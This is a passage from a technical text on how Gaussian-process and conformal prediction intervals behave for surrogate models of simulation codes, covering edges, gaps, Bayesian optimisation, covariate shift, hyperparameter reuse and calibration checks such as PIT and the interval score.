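The jackknife takes its margin from leave-one-out errors. Leaving out an interior run creates a gap of width 2h centered on that run, so the variance of the error is tanh(h). For h = 0.2, the standard deviation is about 0.444, and the 90% margin is 1.645 × 0.444, or about 0.73. The table compares this margin with the GP's.

| Input | GP standard deviation | GP 90% margin | Jackknife 90% margin | Coverage of the jackknife |
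|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between runs | 0.316 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 98% |
| 0.1 beyond the last run | 0.426 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 91% |
| 0.2 beyond the last run | 0.574 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 80% |
| Far away | 1 | 1.64 | 0.73 | 54% |

The constant interval is too wide between the runs because leaving out a run doubles the gap. It soon becomes too narrow beyond the last run. The leave-one-out errors at the two end runs give some information about extrapolation. They have a standard deviation of 0.574, but with 20 runs they raise the margin only from 0.73 to about 0.75.

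The jackknife+ hardly changes this. With this kernel, the prediction beyond the last run depends only on that run, so with 20 runs, 19 of the leave-one-out surrogates make the same prediction there. Normalising does help. If the kernel is right, the normalised intervals match the GP's apart from sampling error in the quantile.

### When the length-scale is wrong

So far the GP has used the correct kernel. Suppose instead that the analyst assumes a length-scale of 0.5 or 2 when the true value is still 1, and calibrates the GP's intervals on the normalised leave-one-out errors of many interior runs. This calibration corrects the intervals' overall scale.

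| Assumed length-scale | Margin at a midpoint | Margin 0.2 beyond the last run | Margin far away | Coverage at a midpoint | Coverage 0.2 beyond the last run | Coverage far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.19 | 91% | 86% | 77% |
| 1 (correct) | 0.52 | 0.94 | 1.64 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 2.32 | 90% | 91% | 98% |

The interval stops widening too early if the length-scale is too short and widens too far if it is too long. Between the runs, though, both models can be almost indistinguishable from one with the correct length-scale. With an exponential kernel, the variance midway between two runs a distance h apart is τ² tanh(h/2ℓ), or roughly τ²h/(2ℓ) when h is much smaller than ℓ. Errors there therefore mostly determine the ratio of τ² to ℓ, which is the same for many pairs of values. Far from the runs, the variance is close to τ², so an analyst can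 learn little about the right width outside the design from a GP that is well calibrated inside it.

Without the calibration step, the coverage errors occur in different places. If the analyst assumes a length-scale of 2 and keeps τ = 1, coverage is only 76% at midpoints and 77% at t = 0.2, but it is correct far from the data.

### Far from the data

Burnaev and Nazarov compared conformal and GP intervals at and beyond the ends of the training range. They drew a function from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel on a grid of 501 points between 0 and 1, then fitted the model to 51 of the points between 0.05 and 0.95. Both intervals widened sharply near the ends of the training range, and the conformal interval closely followed the GP's. Further out, both settled to a constant width.

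For the GP, the 90% margin settles at 1.645 times the fitted standard deviation of a new output, including any noise.

The conformal constant depends on the errors inside the design and on the score. Burnaev and Nazarov derive it for full conformal prediction with in-sample errors. For a kernel with variance 1 and noise variance λ, each run contributes an endpoint whose size tends to

(1 + λ) · |leave-one-out error| / leave-one-out variance

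and the k-th smallest of these is the margin. With the kernel exp(−|x − x′|), h = 0.2 and almost no noise, the leave-one-out errors have a standard deviation of 0.444 and a variance of 0.197. The limiting margin is about 1.645 × 0.444 / 0.197 = 3.70, more than twice the correct 1.64. The same calculation with plain leave-one-out errors gives 0.73, which is less than half the correct margin. Errors normalised by the standard deviation give 1.64.

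All these constants are extrapolated from errors inside the design, and the conformal guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside the range from which the runs were drawn. Using them also assumes that the output returns to the process mean outside the design. If a simulated temperature keeps rising there instead, it will eventually leave any interval of constant width around that mean.

With a stationary kernel, the interval width levels off to a constant far from the data. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studies linear kernels, which restrict the surrogate to linear functions of the inputs. Uncertainty about the slope has a larger effect further from the centre, so the posterior variance grows and the interval keeps widening. This is more cautious for a code whose output has a trend, provided the trend is linear.

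### Gaps inside the design

A large gap between runs has a similar effect, but a milder one at the same distance from the nearest run. With the exponential kernel, the standard deviation is 0.68 in the middle of a gap of width 1, which is 0.5 from the run on each side, and 0.80 at an input 0.5 beyond the last run. The constant margin of 0.73 gives 72% coverage in the middle of the gap and 64% at the input beyond the last run.

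Methods that estimate local difficulty from the errors alone can fail to widen intervals in such gaps, because a few small errors can make a sparse region appear easy to predict. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) illustrates this with simulated data. It puts 85% of the data in two dense regions, with the input between 0 and 1.5 or between 8 and 10, and the rest in a noisier region between them. Two of the methods compared produce intervals of variable width, one by dividing each error by an estimate of its local size and the other by calibrating groups of inputs separately. Both produced wider intervals where the noise was larger, but struggled to widen them in sparse parts such as between 1.5 and 2 and between 7 and 8. The paper's proposed method, EPICSCORE, did widen its intervals there. The comparison is visual, so it doesn't show how much coverage the other methods lost.

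A GP's standard deviation does grow in such gaps, but it grows by the right amount only if the length-scale is right. With a length-scale of 10 and the same variance, the standard deviation in the middle of the gap of width 1 would be 0.22 instead of 0.68.

*CREDO* (2026) proposes a correction for Bayesian models whose intervals widen too little where data are sparse. It builds an envelope from draws of the model's posterior distribution after trimming the extreme ones. It trims less where there is less data near the input, so the envelope stays wider in sparse regions. A conformal step then calibrates the result on average. For a GP with a sensible length-scale, the posterior variance already makes much of this adjustment. The correction seems more useful for surrogates that don't use the distance between inputs, such as regression trees.

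### Edges take up most of a high-dimensional space

With one input, an edge problem affects a small part of the range. Its share grows quickly with the number of inputs. An input in the unit cube is more than 0.05 from every face only if each of its d coordinates lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so the share of the volume within 0.05 of a face is

1 − 0.9^d

In a d-dimensional unit cube, the share of the volume within 0.05 of the boundary is 1 − 0.9^d, which is 10% for d = 1, 19% for d = 2, 47% for d = 6 and 65% for d = 10. The share of grid points on the boundary also grows with dimension. *On Nonparametric Estimation of Covariograms* (2024) repeats an example by the statistician Noel Cressie, in which 2 of 100 points on a line are end points, but 36 of the 100 points in a 10 × 10 square lie on its boundary. In a 10 × 10 × 10 cube, 488 of the 1,000 points lie on the boundary.

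Corners are the extreme case because they cut off the neighbourhood in every coordinate. If the neighbourhood is a small cube centred on the input, only 1/2^d of it lies inside the domain at a corner, which is a quarter in two dimensions and 1/64 in six. But most inputs near the boundary are not near a corner. In ten dimensions, a random input is within 0.05 of a face in one coordinate on average, and only 26% of inputs are that close in two or more.

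The share of inputs near an edge grows with dimension, which changes where a constant-width conformal interval fails. In one dimension, few calibration runs fall near an edge, so the margin mostly reflects errors in the interior and is too small at the ends. In ten dimensions, about two thirds of a random calibration set lies within 0.05 of a face, so the margin already reflects the errors there. The intervals should then be roughly right near a single face, too wide near the centre and too narrow near the corners.

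### Few studies measure coverage by location

These coverage figures come from formulas for a known kernel. Few experiments report coverage by distance from an edge or from the nearest run, and most average over the whole domain. For example, *Valid model-free spatial prediction* (2020) compares conformal intervals with kriging by their average coverage, width and interval score, which rewards high coverage and narrow intervals. Pion and Vazquez also average coverage and width over their test points.

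In one simulation in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, Sen and Saha (2026) placed 501 sites at random, with strongly correlated outputs at neighbouring sites. The constant-width conformal intervals had 91% coverage and an average width of 3.59, while the normalised intervals had 90% coverage and an average width of 2.42. Part of the reduction in width came from better predictions, because the normalised method also used the errors at nearby sites to correct its predictions. The rest presumably came from narrower intervals at sites with many others nearby.

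They also derive a formula for coverage at a particular location. Let κ be the typical size of the standardised error at that location, divided by its typical size among the calibration runs. If the errors are normal and the calibration set is large and not too strongly correlated, the coverage of a 90% interval is about

2Φ(1.645/κ) − 1

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Coverage is 90% when κ = 1 and falls as κ rises. The jackknife example follows the same arithmetic. At 0.2 beyond the last run, κ is 0.574/0.444, or 1.29, which gives 80%.

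In practice κ is unknown at a single location, so Sen and Saha estimate it for a region from held-out observations there. They used this method to identify regions at risk of undercoverage in data from a national network of air pollution monitors. An engineer could do the same for the edge of a design, but would need a separate set of runs near the edge, which the design often lacks.

### Optimisers that crowd the edges

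The effect of edges has received much more attention in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the input with the lowest output in as few runs as possible. After each run, the algorithm updates the surrogate and chooses the next input by a rule such as minimising

m(x) − λσ(x)

where λ now sets how much the search favours uncertain inputs. Early on, the predictions differ little across the domain, so σ(x) dominates and the search goes to the edges.

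Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026), in *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, measured this on test functions with several valleys of the same shape, one of them slightly deeper. In three dimensions, the corner regions made up 2.5% of the volume but received 60% of the first five evaluations after the initial design. The interior made up 35% of the volume and received 2%. The search found the deepest valley in 83% of runs when it was near a corner, but in only 19% when it was in the interior. Three alternative rules, which gave σ(x) less weight near the boundary, found the corner valley in 17% to 33% of runs and the interior one in 50% to 69%. These figures are for λ = 4. At λ = 1 the rules hardly differed, because all of them mostly followed the prediction.

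The pull toward the boundary weakens as runs accumulate. Bånkestad and colleagues tested a two-input function that is nearly flat except in one corner of its domain. A rule that chose the most uncertain input always picked one within 0.05 of the boundary. A rule that combined prediction and uncertainty did so 48% of the time after 5 initial runs, 40% after 10 and 15% after 25. Uniform random choice would give about 15%.

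If the kernel is right, predictions at the edge really are less accurate and the wider interval has the correct coverage, so calling the inflated variance an artefact is misleading for intervals. Using that width to choose runs is a problem, though. A run in a corner removes a lot of uncertainty at the corner itself but little elsewhere, because most of its neighbourhood is outside the domain.

An experiment in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (Cheon, Odgers and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. The optimiser searched one function drawn from a GP on an 11 × 11 × 11 grid and was given the exact kernel. Starting from a single random run, it needed about 94 runs on average to find the best grid point. The total, including the initial runs, fell to about 76 with 16 random initial runs and rose to 81 with 35. In the plotted searches, the optimiser first visited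 the corners farthest from its initial run, although the best point was in the interior. Visiting corners would probably waste fewer runs for a code whose best setting is at the edge.

An optimiser that minimises m(x) − λσ(x), where m(x) is the predicted mean and σ(x) the predicted standard deviation, favours edges and sparse regions because σ(x) is large there. Multiplying σ(x) by a conformal quantile doesn't remove this preference, because it only changes λ. A constant conformal margin does remove it, but it also ends exploration, because subtracting the same number everywhere leaves the minimum of m(x) where it was. The conformal guarantee is also weaker because the optimiser chooses its runs, so they are no longer a random sample.

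Several remedies change the surrogate. Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations*, assume that the minimum is not on the boundary, so the function must rise towards it. When the algorithm proposes an input within 1% of an edge, they skip the run and instead give the GP a virtual observation that the function slopes upwards there. On 100 random three-input functions, this did at least as well as standard optimisation. Bånkestad and colleagues tried a kernel that mirrors the runs at each face, giving edge inputs neighbours on both sides. It removed only 7% of the excess edge selections in two dimensions and 28% in six, since reflected runs add no new information. The mirrored kernel also narrows the intervals at the edge, which is justified only if the function is symmetric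 about that edge.

Other methods leave the surrogate unchanged. *New Heuristics for Parallel and Scalable Bayesian Optimization* (2018) rejects proposed inputs on the edges. In *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*, Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026) consider the related task of learning a whole function, and find that with few runs, always choosing the most uncertain input can do worse than a design fixed in advance. They average the posterior variance over many evenly spread designs, which gives a surface that is nearly flat inside and rises at the boundary. They then use this surface to scale down the variance near the edges when choosing the next run, which consistently improved the reconstruction on 16 synthetic and two real benchmarks. The predictive GP is unchanged, so its intervals still widen at the edge.

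## What breaks the conformal guarantee in practice

Exchangeability can also fail without an optimiser. Most engineers plan their designs, then query the surrogate at some inputs far more often than others, and they usually tune the GP on the same runs they later use to calibrate it. The effect on coverage ranges from almost nothing to the loss of any useful guarantee.

### Planned designs

*Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (2022) points out that randomisation is irrelevant for a code that always returns the same output, and discusses designs that fill the region as uniformly as possible. Engineers use a grid, a Latin hypercube or a Sobol' sequence, which is a fixed list of points that covers the space fairly evenly wherever the engineer stops. These designs remove the randomness that conformal prediction needs.

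A Latin hypercube design breaks exchangeability between the runs and a random test point, even though each run on its own is a uniform random draw. No two runs share a slice of any input, but the test point always lands in slices that runs already occupy. With two inputs, it usually shares its slice of one input with one run and its slice of the other with a different run, which makes it the only point that shares slices with two others. It can therefore be identified even after the points are shuffled, so its error need not be equally likely to take every rank.

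Calibrating on a planned design instead of random runs can be harmless. Suppose an engineer calibrates on 19 runs from a Latin hypercube with one input, which places one run in each of 19 equal slices of the range, and the surrogate's error grows steadily from one end of the range to the other. The 90% margin is the 18th smallest error, which must come from the 18th slice. The coverage therefore lies between 17/19 and 18/19, or 89.5% and 94.7%, and averages 92.1%. Random runs would average 90% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so here the planned design gives coverage that is higher on average and varies less.

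A calibration grid can distort coverage if its spacing lines up with a pattern in the errors. An interpolating surrogate has no error at its training runs and the largest errors between them. If the calibration grid has the same spacing as the training grid, it samples the error at the same relative position in every gap. For the GP with the exponential kernel and a spacing of 0.2 from the previous section, many calibration runs placed at midpoints give a 90% margin that covers a random input between the training runs about 95% of the time. Coverage falls to 79% if the calibration runs all sit a tenth of the way from one training run to the next.

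Leave-one-out errors from an evenly spaced design give conservative intervals. In the same example, the jackknife's constant margin covers the true output at a random input between the runs 99% of the time.

Latin hypercubes in several dimensions seem to behave much like random designs. Hatstatt and colleagues used them for 200-run designs on two test functions, one with three inputs and one with eight, and repeated each experiment 100 times. Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ both reached their target coverage on average. Full conformal coverage varied from design to design about as much as split conformal coverage does with 200 random calibration runs. Latin hypercubes probably behave this way because they spread each input evenly but do little to control combinations of inputs.

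No theorem guarantees that conformal intervals keep their nominal coverage for a new test case when the runs come from a planned design. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage by how much the distribution of the errors changes when the test case trades places with a run. This change is hard to work out for a planned design. Comparing the inputs as well as the errors usually makes the swap easy to detect, so the resulting bound is too loose to be useful.

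An engineer can restore the guarantee by drawing the calibration runs at random, and can still plan the training runs. The rank argument for split conformal prediction treats the fitted surrogate as fixed, so it holds however the engineer chose the training runs. The usual drawback is that the calibration runs do not improve the surrogate.

### Queries that differ from the design

Random calibration runs only help if the queries come from the same distribution. In the earlier example, intervals cover 97.5% in a smooth region with 80% of the inputs and 60% in a rough region with the other 20%. If half of the queries concern the rough region, coverage falls to

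0.5 × 97.5% + 0.5 × 60% = 78.75%

and if all of them do, it falls to 60%. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation between input and output stays the same.

The miss rate can rise only so far if there is a limit on w(x), the density of the queries at x divided by the density of the calibration inputs there. In the example, w is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in the rough region and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in the smooth one. If w never exceeds B, the average miss rate is at most Bα, which is 25% here, compared with an actual 21%. Calibrating at a miss rate of α/B, or 4% here, therefore keeps the average miss rate at or below α without further correction.

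Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the whole function w instead of its maximum. Their weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration run the weight

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

where x is the new input. The new case gets the remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, and counts as an infinitely large score because nobody knows its error. The margin is the smallest q for which the scores up to q carry a total weight of at least 1 − α. When all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal rule. Otherwise, runs from regions that the user asks about more often count for more, and coverage over the queries is again at least 1 − α.

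With many calibration runs, weighting raises the margin in the example from 2.24 to about 3.42 standard deviations of the smooth region's errors. Overall coverage returns to 90%, but it is nearly 100% in the smooth region and 80% in the rough one. The weights correct average coverage for the new mix of queries but not the imbalance between the regions. A score that fits the errors better would help more, because it would make coverage more even across inputs, and coverage that is the same at every input does not depend on where the queries fall.

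Tibshirani and colleagues tested conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five inputs. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest. They also drew a second test set that favoured low values of one input and high values of another. Ordinary 90% conformal intervals covered 90.2% of the original test points and 82.2% of the shifted ones. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% of the shifted points.

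Their coverage varied more from trial to trial, because unequal weights waste data. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the two-region example, this reduces the effective size of the calibration set from 100 runs to 64. In the wing experiment, unweighted intervals calibrated on that smaller number of points had almost exactly the same spread as the weighted ones, so the reduced sample size accounts for the extra variation.

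The guarantee for weighted intervals is also an average over calibration sets. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) studies coverage for a single data set with weighted versions of split conformal, full conformal and jackknife+, assuming that w is known. Bounds of this kind can be very pessimistic when they depend on the largest weight. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where w is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. Only about 1% of queries fall in the high-weight region, but a bound scaled by the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

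The weights depend on the densities of the calibration and query inputs. A surrogate user often knows the first, having chosen it, and may have specified the second too. Otherwise, the analyst can train a classifier to tell query inputs from calibration inputs and use its odds as weights, which takes no extra runs of the code. In the wing experiment, weights estimated this way with logistic regression and with random forests both gave 91.0% coverage.

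### Where there are no runs

Reweighting can't provide information about a region where nobody ran the code. If the calibration inputs have zero density there, the ratio w is infinite, and there are no errors from that region to weight more heavily. Tibshirani and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem.

Weighted conformal prediction can return an infinite interval just because there are too few calibration runs. This happens when the new case carries more than a share α of the total weight. The weights of n calibration runs add up to about n, so a finite 90% interval needs roughly n ≥ 9w(x), where w(x) is the weight of the new case. A query in the rough region needs about 23 calibration runs, instead of the 9 needed when w(x) = 1. With 19 runs, 15 in the smooth region and 4 in the rough one, every query in the rough region gets an infinite interval, while queries in the smooth region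 get finite ones.

Estimated weights can hide this. In about 2% of the cases in the wing experiment, the random forest gave an input probability 1 of coming from the query set, which made its weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore kept the estimated probability between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the odds at 99. The cap is harmless as a numerical fix, but if an engineer had 1,000 calibration runs with odds near 1 and asked about an input far from all of them, the new case would carry 99/1,099, or 9%, of the weight. The method would then return a finite interval based entirely on errors measured far from that input.

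A GP gives a finite interval at the same input. As Jaber and colleagues note, a GP uses the distribution of the inputs only through the design, so the interval at x doesn't depend on how often x is queried. Far from the runs, the interval's width levels off, as it does beyond an edge. If the function is a draw from the assumed process, coverage is correct at that input and under any mix of queries. If it isn't, the interval still looks plausible, but the user has no nearby run to check it against. The infinite conformal interval is useless for design work, but it does show the engineer where to run the code.

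### Runs chosen by the surrogate

Optimisation shifts the search towards unfamiliar inputs, and it also lets the surrogate's errors influence which input is chosen next. Suppose ten candidate inputs have the same true output, and the surrogate's predictions there have independent normal errors. At each candidate, a 90% interval has a 5% chance of being too low, meaning that it lies entirely below the true output. An engineer looking for the lowest output picks the candidate with the lowest prediction, and its interval contains the true output only if none of the ten intervals is too low. This happens with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, although each interval had 90% coverage before the selection.

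Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. Their example is a protein engineer who trains a model on measured sequences and uses it to propose a better one. They extend weighted conformal prediction to this setting by asking, for each run i, how likely it is that the selection step would have proposed xᵢ if run i had been the new case. To compute the weight for a candidate output y, the analyst

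1. removes run i from the data and adds the new input with output y,
2. refits the surrogate and repeats the selection step, which gives a new distribution of proposals, and
3. divides the density of that distribution at xᵢ by the density from which the original runs came.

The resulting set has at least 1 − α coverage for any surrogate and any number of runs. Computing it can require refitting the surrogate for every run and every candidate output, which is practical for a small GP but slow if the interval is needed at many inputs.

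The theorem also requires the selection step to draw its proposal at random, and only from regions the original runs could have reached. An optimiser that always picks the single best input fails this condition when the inputs are continuous. Its proposals have zero density at every earlier run, so the new case gets all the weight and the interval is infinite.

Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, avoid this by treating the optimiser's rule as a probability distribution. They take the density of the next query to be proportional to exp(a(x)), where a(x) is the value the rule assigns to running the code at x. They also use the weights to steer the search. In a two-input illustration, all eight initial runs lie in one corner of the square, and the standard rule jumps to an input far from them. The conformal version, with α set to about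 0.35, keeps the search where the new case's weight is below α, which is where a finite interval is possible. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary optimiser, and smaller values keep the search closer to the data.

They report that this often improved coverage at the queried inputs considerably without slowing the search. But their guarantee assumes that the existing runs are independent random draws, which they acknowledge stops being true once the optimiser has collected some of the data itself. The improvement in later rounds is therefore an empirical finding.

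The selection does not affect a GP's guarantee if the function really is a draw from the assumed process, because the interval already conditions on the data that led to the choice. Fannjiang and colleagues doubt that this theoretical advantage helps much in practice, since it is unclear what guarantee the posterior variance offers without that assumption.

For conformal intervals in sequential work, Pion and Vazquez (2025) suggest recalibrating periodically and checking calibration with weights that map the visited inputs to the distribution of interest. Once the search has ended, a safer option is to fix the surrogate, draw fresh random inputs from the region the search settled on, and calibrate on those alone. Nine runs are enough for a finite 90% interval, which is valid for random queries in that region. The interval isn't valid for the input with the best prediction, for the reason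 given in the ten-candidate example, but a single run there gives the exact answer.

### Hyperparameters fitted on the calibration runs

A GP's conformal intervals lose their strict guarantee if the hyperparameters are fitted to the same runs that supply the scores, even when the design is random and the queries come from the same distribution. Maximum likelihood favours length-scales that make those runs easy to predict from one another. The new case had no influence on the length-scales, so the calibration errors tend to be slightly smaller than the error on the new case.

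For the jackknife+, the solution is to repeat the whole fitting procedure, including hyperparameter estimation, without each run i in turn. The error at run i then comes from a surrogate that run i did not influence, as the proof requires.

Hatstatt and colleagues show how large the effect can be when the fitting procedure makes many choices. A sparse polynomial expansion first selects a small number of terms and then estimates their coefficients. With 40 runs of the three-input function, it kept about 23 of 84 possible terms. When they selected the terms once, using all the runs, and kept them fixed in the leave-one-out fits, the coverage of the jackknife+ intervals was clearly below the nominal level. Repeating the selection in every leave-one-out fit brought average coverage back close to the nominal level.

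A GP has far fewer hyperparameters to set, usually one length-scale per input plus a variance and a mean. Pion and Vazquez (2025) measured the effect of using the same runs to choose the hyperparameters and to make predictions. They applied CPS-GP, the conformal method that returns a whole distribution, to Hartmann6, a standard test function with six inputs. Of the functions they tried, it was the most difficult for their method. With designs of 5, 10 and 20 runs per input, they chose the hyperparameters on the same runs, on a part of the runs that they then excluded from the predictions, and on a separate set of 60 runs that a real user would not have. They averaged each result over 100 repetitions with 4,000 test inputs.

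Average coverage matched the nominal level when the hyperparameters came from the separate set. When runs were reused, coverage was too low, especially for the smallest designs. The difference shrank as the design grew, and beyond about 20 runs per input the results with and without splitting were nearly identical. In a larger design, each run has less effect on the fitted length-scales, so it matters less that the new case had no influence on them.

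The table gives the root mean squared prediction error and the calibration error, which is the largest gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies over all levels.

| Runs that set the hyperparameters | Prediction error, 30 runs | Prediction error, 60 runs | Prediction error, 120 runs | Calibration error, 30 runs | Calibration error, 60 runs | Calibration error, 120 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
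| Separate set of 60 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| All runs, reused | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 20%, predictions from the rest | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 50%, predictions from the rest | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 80%, predictions from the rest | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Splitting the runs made the predictions worse at every design size. With 120 runs, where reuse hardly affects coverage, splitting raised the prediction error by at least 40%. The errors for the even split are out of line with those for the splits on either side of it, possibly because a few fits failed badly, so their exact size may be unreliable. Splitting improved calibration only for the even split with 30 runs, and only slightly. Pion and Vazquez therefore reuse the runs in the rest of their experiments.

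That seems a sensible choice for designs with 20 or more runs per input, but with ten inputs it would mean 200 runs, more than many slow codes allow. For smaller designs, refitting the GP with each run left out keeps every run in use and takes only extra computing time. The refits also show how much the length-scales change when one run is missing. If they barely change, reusing the runs probably does little harm, though Pion and Vazquez note that nobody has yet proved this for their method.

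## How to judge a wider or a narrower interval

An interval's width alone does not show how reliable it is. Pion and Vazquez (2024) found that conformal calibration widened a GP's intervals on one test function and narrowed them on another, and left them better calibrated both times. To decide which of two intervals to trust more, an engineer has to compare their widths with the surrogate's errors, preferably on runs not used to fit or calibrate it.

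### Four cases

The table compares four sets of intervals, all with a nominal level of 90%, for the earlier example of a code that is smooth over 80% of the inputs and rough over the rest. The surrogate's errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in the smooth region and about 2.7 in the rough one.

| Intervals | Margin, smooth region | Margin, rough region | Average margin | Coverage, smooth | Coverage, rough | Coverage overall |
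|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | ±1.00 | ±2.66 | 1.33 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Too wide | ±2.50 | ±6.66 | 3.33 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Right on average, wrong by region | ±2.24 | ±2.24 | 2.24 | 97.5% | 60% | 90% |
| Right on average and by region | ±1.64 | ±4.38 | 2.19 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

When coverage is below the nominal level, as in the top row, the wider of two intervals is better until coverage reaches that level. When coverage is well above the nominal level, the narrower one is better. For an engineer worried about misses, asking for a 99% level is clearer than keeping intervals that have a lower nominal level but cover 99%.

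A single multiplier can fix either the intervals that are too narrow or those that are too wide, because their widths already vary correctly between the regions. No multiplier can fix the constant margin, even though its overall coverage is exactly right and its average margin is within 3% of the correct one. An engineer who checked only those two numbers would miss the problem. The intervals in the bottom row are better, although they are almost twice as wide in the rough region. If two sets of intervals both have the right coverage overall and in each region, the narrower set is preferable.

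### How many test runs a coverage check needs

The basic check is empirical coverage. The engineer runs the code at m new inputs, chosen at random from the distribution of interest, and counts the share of outputs that fall inside their intervals. If the true coverage is p, this share has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/m)

At 90% coverage, the standard error of the measured coverage is 6.7 percentage points with 20 test runs, 3 with 100 and 1 with 900. Twenty runs therefore reveal only large errors in coverage. Intervals with a true coverage of 80% contain at least 18 of 20 test outputs about one time in five. Separating 85% from 90% by two standard errors takes about 200 runs, which is more than many projects with slow codes can run in total. High levels are harder to check because misses are rare. If 99% intervals actually cover only 97%, a test with 100 runs will show at most one miss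 about one time in five.

The sampling error from a finite test set adds to the variation between calibration sets. With 99 calibration runs and 100 test runs, each source has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points around 90%.

Jaber and colleagues allow for some of this variation when they compare kernels. They accept a set of intervals if its test coverage is above the 10th percentile of the Beta distribution for the number of training runs. In their nuclear example, with 800 training runs, the threshold for 90% intervals is 88.6%. But this threshold doesn't account for the noise from testing on 200 runs. Intervals with a true coverage of exactly 90% would fail about a quarter of the time.

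### Checking all levels together

Intervals can be right at 90% and wrong at 50% or 99%. The integrated absolute error (IAE), which Pion and Vazquez credit to Marrel and Iooss, averages the gap over all levels:

IAE = ∫₀¹ | coverage at level (1 − α) − (1 − α) | dα

The IAE is 0 for perfect calibration and 0.5 at worst, when the intervals contain every output at every level or no outputs at any level. If a GP's errors are normal but either twice or half as large as σ(x) implies, the IAE is about 0.2, so it can't be used to tell whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide.

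Two cases with nearly the same IAE can also differ in coverage at the level that matters. With the Laplace errors discussed earlier, the IAE is about 0.075 and the GP's 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes. With normal errors that are 28% larger than σ(x) implies, the IAE is 0.078, but the 90% intervals cover only 80%.

The probability integral transform (PIT) keeps the direction of the error. For each test run, it is the probability that the surrogate gave to outputs at or below the true one. For a GP,

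PIT = Φ( (f(x) − m(x)) / σ(x) )

so an output 1.645 posterior standard deviations above the prediction has a PIT value of 0.95. A calibrated surrogate gives PIT values that spread evenly between 0 and 1. Pion and Vazquez (2025) describe how to read a histogram of them. Piles at both ends mean that the intervals are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means that they are too wide. A pile at one end only means that the surrogate errs mostly in one direction. Coverage doesn't show this, because intervals whose misses all lie on one side can still have 90% coverage.

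The calibration error in the Hartmann6 table is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the PIT values and a uniform one. Pion and Vazquez prove that the IAE is never more than twice this gap. Small test sets inflate the gap, because even a perfectly calibrated surrogate has an average gap of about 0.87/√m with m test runs, or 0.09 with 100.

### Calibrated but useless

A flat PIT histogram doesn't make predictions useful, as an extreme example by Pion and Vazquez demonstrates. Suppose a code returns the same number c at every input between 0 and 1. At input x, the surrogate predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean

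c + Φ⁻¹(x)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The prediction rises from c − 2.3 at x = 0.01 to c + 2.3 at x = 0.99, and heads off to infinity at the two ends. Anyone who had seen a few runs of the code would reject it. But the PIT value at x is 1 − x, which is uniform if the inputs are, so the calibration is perfect at every level. The 90% intervals are all 3.29 wide. They contain c at every input between 0.05 and 0.95 and at none outside that range.

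Calibrated predictions can also be poor in less obvious ways. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 outcomes, each normal with variance 1 around a mean μ that itself varied from case to case with variance 1. They then compared several forecasters:

- One knows μ each time and predicts the correct distribution, so the 90% intervals are 3.3 wide.
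- Another ignores μ and always predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which gives intervals 4.7 wide.
- A third hands each forecast at random to one of three students. One student aims half a unit too high, another half a unit too low, and the last overstates the spread.

All three produce essentially flat histograms, although the students' forecasts are wrong every time. Ignoring μ is equivalent to using a surrogate that always gives the overall spread of the code's outputs, whatever the input. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximising sharpness (how concentrated the predictions are) subject to calibration.

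### The interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from l to u at the nominal level 1 − α,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the true output to the interval)

The interval score is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance from the output to the interval, which is zero if the output is inside. Lower scores are better. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025) points out that, unlike plain coverage, the score penalises excessive width, and its penalty for a miss grows with the size of the miss. At the 90% level, 2/α is 20, so a miss by 0.1 adds as much to the score as 2 units of width.

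Suppose one method gives intervals of width 1.0 that miss 20% of the time, by 0.3 on average. Another gives intervals of width 1.5 that miss 10% of the time, by 0.25 on average. Their average scores are

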